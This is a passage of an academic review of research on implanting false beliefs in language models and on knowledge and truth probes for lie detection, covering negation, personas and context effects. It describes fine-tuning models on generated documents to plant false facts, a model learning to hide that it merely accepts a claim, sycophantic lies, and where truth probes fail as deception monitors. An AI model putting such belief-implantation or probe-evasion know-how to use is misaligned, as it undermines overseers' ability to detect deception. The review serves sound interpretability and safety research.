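Researchers can also study belief by giving a model a false one and observing its behavior. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible events dated after the model's training data ended, and others were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three ways of implanting a fact: putting a persuasive system prompt before the conversation, editing the model's weights directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

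They define belief depth by generality, robustness and similarity to genuine knowledge inside the model. One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test generality, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had another model argue against that fact for four turns.

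Both prompting and document training led models to use the implanted facts in related tasks, while editing the weights mostly failed. In the robustness tests, prompted models often abandoned the fact, as one would expect if they had only accepted it for the conversation. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most implausible facts. Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, given up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, changed its position midway in 10% of cases or fewer. These rates leave out ambiguous responses, which the judging model skipped, so they may overstate how decided the models were.

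A standard truth probe tended to classify the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false, both after document training and after prompting. The probe thus gave similar readings for facts that models defended and facts that they gave up when challenged, which is a concern for probe-based lie detection.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained each probe on all but one of the 60 topics. When they implanted facts by training the model on documents, the probes detected none of the false facts dated after the model's original training data ended, two of the five about earlier events, and most of the other false facts. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact,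 because the generated documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe could have picked up traces of that style.

To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the document-trained models, did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers also added warnings to the training documents. Stating that a document was false barely weakened belief in the more plausible facts. A Spinozan would predict roughly this result, although the Spinozan's claim is about a single reading and not about training. But a model trained on conversations in which it was told to pretend did not believe the facts once those instructions were gone, so models can learn to speak as if something were true without coming to believe it.

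Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that section, and tested it on facts it had not seen. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because, when it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, which is a good sign of acceptance rather than belief.

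The trained model was still less robust than models trained on one fact at a time, especially when a user challenged it. Its J-lens readout contained few words for falsity, about as many as when it recalled true facts. This suggests that the model did not internally mark the fact as false, but a model that only supposed the fact might also have no such words active. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for not mentioning the source. The belief rate rose, but they warn that this made the rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on the behaviour it measures. A model might learn to hide that it is only accepting a claim.

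### Whether a model has one set of beliefs

Some models pass one test of a belief and fail another. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. There may be no single answer to what the model believed about gravity, because its dispositions differed between the two tasks.

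Personas raise the same difficulty, and the type of training matters. The historical figures described above came from fine-tuning on questions answered in character. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models more intensively, on a written description of the character's outlook and reflections in the character's voice. The resulting models defended the figures' false beliefs 62% of the time and used them in related reasoning 70% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their truth-probe scores also shifted further. These results make it less convincing to say that the models were only playing a part, although their system prompt still named the character.

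Beliefs can also differ between two runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Responses from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but predictions were generally better when both came from the same line.

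A model might therefore answer "Canberra" in most conversations and honestly reason its way to "Sydney" in another. A detector that infers the model's belief from the other conversations would wrongly classify "Sydney" as a lie.

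## Correct answers that probes find and the model does not give

A knowledge probe sometimes ranks the correct answer above the answer the model gave. Several researchers conclude from such cases that models know more than they say. A model that withheld a belief would produce this pattern, but so would a model that considered the correct answer and favored another, or one that made an error in producing its output.

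### Ranking answers by internal and external scores

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question from small models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, then used a probe trained to detect errors to select the answer most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. They concluded that a model may encode which answer is correct and still generate a wrong one.

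Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of knowledge. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if K is significantly higher on average with the internal score than with the best external one.

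One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
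| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. However, K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, so it rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. K can therefore be perfect even when the probe doesn't indicate that the model holds any of the answers true.

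The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The probe's K was higher than the best external K for every model and topic, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The researchers trained the probe on questions the model answered correctly, so, as in the ally trials of Jayabahu's game, it could have learned to track the model's answer instead of the true one. But a probe that tracked the model's answer would have ranked BMW first in the Volvo example, and this one did not. The probe also outperformed the model's probability of generating an answer, which is good evidence that it learned something other than which answer the model would give.

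### Recognising an answer and producing it

A probe can sometimes identify a correct answer that the model practically never gives. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list by hand, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

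However, to score "Volvo Buses", the researchers had to run the model on the question followed by "Volvo Buses". The probe's reading therefore shows that the model can recognise the correct answer when given it, but not that the answer was active in the run that produced "BMW". P(True) also tests recognition, and it was the best external score for every model and topic. Similarly, a knowledge probe might score "Canberra" above "Sydney" when given each in turn, even if "Canberra" was never a candidate when the model answered "Sydney".

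People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and failing to recall it isn't lying. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in much larger models, using only what the models wrote. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They define a model as encoding a fact if it can usually supply the fact after reading the text that preceded it in the article, and as knowing the fact if it can usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a direct question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

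GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. Models were worse at producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no worse at picking the correct answers from a list.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model succeeded at each task and question 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. The real effect is smaller, because a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer another correctly. The definitions also can't explain the result for reverse questions, which compares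 the same kinds of test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out what looks like hidden knowledge.

### Picking out the correct candidate afterwards

Studies of unspoken answers face a further problem when the researcher already knows the truth. Suppose she examines 100 questions a model answered incorrectly, and for 60 of them the correct answer is among the five most active candidates. She might report that the model knew the answer 60% of the time, but she used the answer key to pick it out of the five. If the order of the candidates is unrelated to the truth, a colleague without the key would have to guess and would be right on about 12 of the 60. Narrowing five candidates to one takes log₂5, or about 2.3 bits of information per question, and here the researcher supplies it.

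Searching across layers makes the problem worse. If the correct answer has a one-in-five chance of leading at each of ten independent layers, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of leading at one or more of them. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

Picking out "Canberra" from the top 25 words of a J-lens readout requires already knowing that it is the correct answer. Rana's near misses have a milder version of this problem. A correct answer whose centroid ranks first doesn't have to be picked out of a list, but Rana still needed the answer key to tell which wrong answers were near misses.

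The overall improvement that Orgad and colleagues report avoids this problem, because their probe chose among the 30 answers without using the answer key. The gains of 30 to 40 points do not entirely avoid it, because they came from groups of questions that the researchers had defined partly by how often the model was right. In one group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, so choosing its most common answer failed by definition.

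K also uses the answer key only to mark answers, but the list of candidate answers may depend on the key. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose from the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the missing correct answers by hand, it reached 32.0%. Most of the improvement therefore required already knowing the correct answer and adding it to the list.

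Another safeguard is to compare the correct answer with decoys, which are wrong answers of the same type. If a random wrong city appears among the five leading candidates for 55 of the 100 questions, finding the right one for 60 means very little. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) builds this comparison into its measure, counting a correct answer as readable if its first token scores higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to questions of the same type. Each token gets its best score from the middle layers, so the search across layers helps the decoys as much as the correct answer. With eight decoys, chance would make one answer in nine readable, or 11%. A probe trained on random labels found 10% to 15%.

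### Correct answers that lose at the output

Ruscio and Thompson read the activations just before the model answers, so their results are about how the model produces an answer, not whether it recognizes a correct one. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the method (the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, or a trained probe). The methods often disagreed about individual questions, and all three found the correct answer together in only 10% to 16% of failures.

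These rates are well above chance, but a readable answer need not have ranked first at any layer. The decoys are other answers of the right type and may not include the wrong answer the model gave. For example, "Canberra" could score higher than "Lima", "Oslo" and six other capitals at every layer and still score lower than "Sydney" throughout.

At the final layer, what matters is the margin between the correct token's score and the highest score of any other word. The researchers tested this by changing the final activation h along u, the output direction of the correct token:

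h′ = h + (T − u·h)u

The change sets the activation's component along u to T, its median value when the model answers correctly. This made the correct first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. But the complete answer was correct in at most 38% of cases, because a wrong name can start with the same token as the correct one. Since the researchers chose u using the correct answer, the first-token result shows how much support that answer lacked, not that the model was withholding it.

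Ruscio and Thompson compared failures in which a probe could read the correct answer with failures in which it could not, matching the two groups so that their margins were similar. The readable answers were restored less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. One might have expected them to be easier to restore, as answers the model had nearly given. Ruscio and Thompson stress that readability is not a state of belief.

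Models may favour common words when choosing between answers. The final activation averaged over all questions already favoured the wrong answer in 67% to 82% of failures, and this preference correlated with token frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures, so frequency alone explains few of them.

### Uncertain answers and better calibration

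A probe can also be more accurate than the model's answers without finding anything the model firmly holds. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with queries, meaning the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. They divided the disagreements into three kinds:

| Kind of disagreement | Query | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Uncertain |
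| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

They put "deception" in quotation marks because a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

When a model confabulates, probes have an advantage in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model's activations contain only weak evidence about 100 yes-or-no questions. When queried, the model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers and gets 50 right, while the probe assigns 55% to each of its answers and gets 55 right. The probe is better calibrated and slightly more accurate, but it has not found a confident belief about any of the questions.

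Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. For GPT-J, probing was 62.5% accurate on general yes-or-no questions and querying was 61.8% accurate. On science questions, the figures were 88.6% and 84.1%. The probe and the query rarely contradicted each other confidently on either dataset. A suitably weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. This would be surprising if the probe read the model's belief and the query was merely a distorted report of it.

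The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where confident contradictions were fairly common. The probe was right 71.0% of the time and the queries only 50.4%, which is close to chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think a better one would probably change this result. A model that gives almost the same answer to every question would also be right about half the time on a balanced set.

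### A misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%, but a linear probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument left out of the probe's training.

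The output scores contained most of this information too. Let m be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", which for one-token answers is the same as the log-odds δ. m was larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. But the model answers "yes" whenever m is positive, and m was positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered "yes".

When the researchers replaced the threshold of 0 with one of about 2.93, fitted on other types of argument, accuracy rose to 81%. For example, a valid conclusion with m = 3.5 and an invalid one with m = 2.4 both get a "yes" at a threshold of 0, but only the valid one does at 2.93. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by shifting the margins towards 0.

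This design has no selection problem, since every question has the same possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the same threshold. Comparing m with the probe also helps locate the cause of wrong answers. If m separates right from wrong but the answers don't, the threshold is causing the errors. If only the probe separates them, the output direction misses something the model has computed. Villuri and colleagues call this concealment, without implying any intent. If neither separates them, the model may have no correct answer to find. For example, when the model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the AUROC was 0.54 for m and 0.58 for the probe.

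Concealment in this sense was smaller in larger models. The probe's AUROC exceeded that of m by 0.076 in the smallest model, 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. Some concealment remained at 4 billion parameters, where the probe correctly judged 63% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged. But some of the probe's success didn't depend on the logic, because in the smallest model a probe given only the conclusions, without the premises, still reached an AUROC of 0.817.

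Output scores can also contain information that the answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether an object such as a blue sphere was present. The researchers could work out the object's size and material from the highest output scores for the one-word reply, though the question mentioned neither. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answer may therefore have found only information that the output scores also contain.

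A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the order, and therefore K, unchanged. They also compared their probe with output scores from the start. A bias that differs between answers, such as a preference for common names, could still explain some of the gap between the probe's K and the K calculated from the probability of generating each answer.

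### Difficulty, wording and association

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct may respond to properties that merely accompany correctness, such as the difficulty of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On complete test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, because two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore held some information about its own factual accuracy that the other model's lacked, but much less than the probes' overall accuracy suggested. K avoids the problem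 of question difficulty because it compares answers to the same question.

The form of an answer can also predict whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model.

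Strong associations are harder to rule out. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, identified such errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and checking whether the output changed substantially. For Llama-3-8B, standard detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that didn't depend on an association with the subject.

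Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, regardless of whether the result is true. If they are right, a probe might score "Sydney" as highly as "Canberra", since both are strongly associated with Australia. So a high score for "Canberra" might reflect that association rather than a judgement that it is the capital.

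### Which findings fit a withheld belief

All of these experiments used ordinary questions, and nothing in the prompts gave the models a reason to mislead. The models were therefore unlikely to be withholding correct answers, and several of the results more directly support a different explanation.

The model that always answered "yes" is the clearest case of a fault at the output. Villuri and colleagues found the same bias, somewhat weaker, in the base version of the model, so it didn't come from the later training that teaches a model to please users. A motive to deceive would also be a strange explanation, because a single constant largely corrects the error.

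The failures that Ruscio and Thompson studied look more like cases in which another answer outweighed the correct one. A model sometimes answered a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Copying the activation from the successful run into the failed one, three-quarters of the way through the layers, restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of these cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%. Support for the correct answer thus varied with the prompt's format, and a change of format gives a model no reason to conceal an answer.

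The correct answers that a model recognises but almost never generates are the best evidence here for an unspoken belief. They show that the model has information it doesn't express, and neither difficulty nor a misplaced threshold explains this gap. But failing to recall an answer is different from withholding it. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that K doesn't test related facts, so it can't show that the information guides the model's other behaviour, as a belief would.

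Lying would produce the confident contradictions seen on CREAK, but so would a biased output, and the model's near-chance accuracy makes bias more likely. So if a knowledge probe ranks Canberra first and the model answers "Sydney" to a plain question, a better first guess than a lie is that the model failed to recall "Canberra" or that "Sydney" outcompeted it.

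## What a truth probe's reading of a statement refers to

Unlike a knowledge probe, a truth probe scores a complete statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". We therefore know which claim is being judged, whereas the J-lens can find the word "Canberra" without showing which claim it belongs to. It is still unclear whose judgment of the claim the probe reads.

The statement about Sydney is false, but a model that has learned incorrect geography may take it to be true. The statement could also be true in a novel that the prompt quotes, or according to a misinformed tourist whom the model is playing. Truth probes usually learn from labels that record whether statements are actually true, but a lie detector needs to detect whether the model takes them to be true.

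### Three ways to find a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). The probe was a small four-layer neural network that read activations from Facebook's OPT 6.7b. They trained it on statements about five topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. Accuracy was highest for capitals, which overlapped heavily with the cities in the training data.

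Labels limit training to claims whose truth researchers already know. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for the two. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

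consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, but its confidence loss would then be 0.25. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce that loss to 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce it to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 no matter how unsure the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, this means the outputs are not the model's credences.

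Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. But accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the same basic architecture as current chat models. Levinstein and Herrmann had worse results with LLaMA 30b, where their CCS probes had very low losses but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The minimum is 50%, because a researcher can always swap a probe's two outputs. The last-layer probe had learned to detect negation. Its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true.

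A better version might avoid this mistake, but consistency would still not be enough to single out truth. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" could satisfy the consistency loss just as well as a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled statements, using the difference of means described in the first section as the truth direction. To test this direction and others, they moved the activations of false statements along each one and measured how much more likely the model became to call the statements true. According to a summary in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), the difference of means raised this probability more than the directions from logistic regression or CCS did. This is better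 evidence than accuracy alone because it shows that the direction can affect the model's verdict. However, a direction that only made the model more likely to output the word "true" would also pass the test.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe had learned truth by negating some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe for truth should give opposite scores to the two statements. They first trained the probes on affirmative statements about other topics, then added affirmative statements about the test topic and negated statements about a different topic to the training data.

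| Test statements | Accuracy across three late layers |
|---|---|
| Science facts | 81–83% |
| Negated science facts | 37–41% |
| Negated science facts, after the extra training | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | 43–56% |
| Negated companies, after the extra training | 57–63% |

Accuracies well below 50% mean that the probe often gave a negated statement the score its affirmative version deserved. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They proposed that models represent truth along two directions, one general and one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, the activation is

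h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general direction, and the vector t_P is the polarity-dependent direction.

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital | −1 | +1 | −1 |
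| Canberra is not the capital | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sydney is not the capital | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the statement mentions Canberra, so t_P records whether the city and the description belong together and ignores the word "not". In affirmative statements, τ and τp are equal, and a difference-of-means probe trained only on these learns the direction t_G + t_P. In negated statements, τp equals −τ, and the part of the probe's score that depends on truth is proportional to

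τ·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ·(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe reverses true and false for every negated statement.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, observed this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onward, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on the same data classified negated statements well.

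Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. They used an older model and nonlinear probes, and their original training data contained few negations. Any of these differences might matter. But a probe that does well on affirmative statements may only be measuring whether the things a statement mentions go together. Such a probe would score "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true.

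### How far truth directions generalise

Poulis and colleagues also found that the layer where probes can read truth depends on the work needed to check a claim. For simple facts about cities, probes were almost perfect in early to middle layers. Equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" required later layers, as did claims that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. When the list had only two cities, probes could again read truth in early layers, probably because the model could check each city without counting. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the truth directions and sometimes improved their transfer to other factual tasks. A probe's failure on a difficult claim may therefore mean that the model had not yet computed whether the claim was true by the layer the probe read.

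In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead varied the kind of truth, training probes on statements that were true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types transferred well to the others. The fictional type covers statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in *The Lord of the Rings* but describes no real event. A probe that scores this statement as true can't be strictly tracking whether statements match the real world. Its reading better fits a looser property, such as correctness by the standards the statement invokes.

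The same probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on two further datasets, one of which contained sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model changed its answer to match the user's. Some of these responses may not have been lies, because a model could reasonably treat the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics as evidence. If it did, it would have changed its verdict, leaving no lie for a truth probe to detect.

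In the other dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, and the researchers labelled true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked only factual truth should have scored near 0 and one that tracked only what the user expected should have scored near 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither kind of probe.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it performed well on every one. They conclude that models have several truth directions, some more general than others, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. To support this, they removed four general directions from the activations and trained new probes on single domains. These probes still worked on their own domain, but their performance fell towards chance on the others.

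They also found a way to predict how well a probe trained on domain A would transfer to domain B. Their measure compares its direction, w_A, with the direction w_B of a probe trained on B itself:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives more weight to directions along which they vary a lot. The weighted measure explained 98% of the differences in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. This is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe will usually be successful too. The formula still explains how two nearly perpendicular directions can produce similar readings.

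Training a model as an assistant appears to separate sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters). In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 and 0.62. A developer who tested a truth probe only before this training would therefore overestimate how well it detects sycophantic lies in the finished assistant.

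### Sentences that come before the statement

The text before a statement in a conversation may change a probe's reading of it. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. One asked whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises stated that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the final sentence said that a particular answer was correct or incorrect. The researchers measured how the premises changed the probability the probe assigned to that sentence.

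A difference-of-means probe on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, gave sentences an average probability of being true of 0.49 when they stood alone, 0.71 after supporting premises, and 0.31 after contradicting ones. These changes are sensible, but irrelevant premises moved the probability about 0.8 times as far as relevant ones, and strings of random characters about 0.7 times as far. Training the probe with premises present reduced these figures to about 0.6 and 0.5. A change in the reading is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its verdict, since meaningless text can also change the reading substantially.

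A premise could properly affect the reading in two ways. The model might take the premise as given because the text asserts it, or it might rely on its own judgement of whether the premise is true. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of the OLMo model and found that, in its later layers, the one trained to follow instructions tended to take the premise as given. This resembles what Bratman calls acceptance. If a user writes that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last year, a truth probe may then score "Sydney is the capital" as true, even though the model has accepted the claim only for that conversation.

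The researchers also moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama2-13b towards "false" along a probe's direction, then read the later sentence along the same direction. The probe's probability for sentences that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore has some influence on how the model processes later claims, although the experiment measured a probe reading and not the model's later output.

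Context could change the representation of truth by turning a statement's truth vector or by changing the vector's length. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures these two effects separately, but a probe would confuse them. If the vector turns by an angle φ and its length is multiplied by r, a probe aligned with the original vector gives a difference between true and false that is r·cos φ times the original. Halving the length halves this difference, and so does turning the vector by 60°. A turn of more than 90° reverses the sign of the difference, and therefore the probe's readings.

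### The scholar from 1500

Models also represent what other people believe. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) that used short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Linear probes could accurately read both whether a claim was true in the story and whether the character believed it. A model that represents both could use either when it speaks as the character.

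In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested which of these verdicts a truth probe follows, and whether the model's answer depends on what the probe reads. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar in 1500, then gave them false claims that people believed at the time. The models called 41% to 89% of these claims true with the persona, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

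Taken alone, this would suggest that the persona changes the model's verdict and that the verdict then determines its answer. If so, removing the truth directions from the activations should bring the answers back towards the baseline. To remove a direction u of length 1, a researcher typically computes

h′ = h − (u·h)u

so that nothing remains along u. Ghosh found that removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Suppose the persona raises the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, an effect of 60 percentage points. A 13% reduction would remove about 8 of those points, and the model would still call 57% of the falsehoods true.

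Ghosh also applied a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

A probe can therefore predict an answer very well without measuring what produces it. The persona seems to move the activation along the truth direction and, separately, to change the answer through some other feature. Because both effects depend on the persona, they rise and fall together, which explains the high correlation. If a model's truth reading for "Sydney is the capital" rose along with its tendency to say so, that would not show that either caused the other.

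Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect holds in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. The removal test can also mislead if a model stores a verdict in several places, because removing one copy may change little even when the answer depends on the verdict. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found at least five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each separated true from false across every domain. But their interventions give Ghosh's finding some support. Steering along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

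Sturgeon and colleagues, whose work with historical figures was described in the fifth section, found much smaller changes in the probe's readings. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a figure's answers raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods the figure would have believed. The more intensive training in the figure's outlook raised them by 0.12. After they trained a model to be broadly misaligned, its scores for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

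The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods the figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Under a persona prompt, the believed falsehoods scored higher relative to the rejected ones for all 15 personas, so the probes did respond to the figure's viewpoint. But the believed falsehoods still scored below statements the model normally treats as true. In both studies, what the model said changed far more than the truth direction can explain.

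### When truth coincides with the intended output

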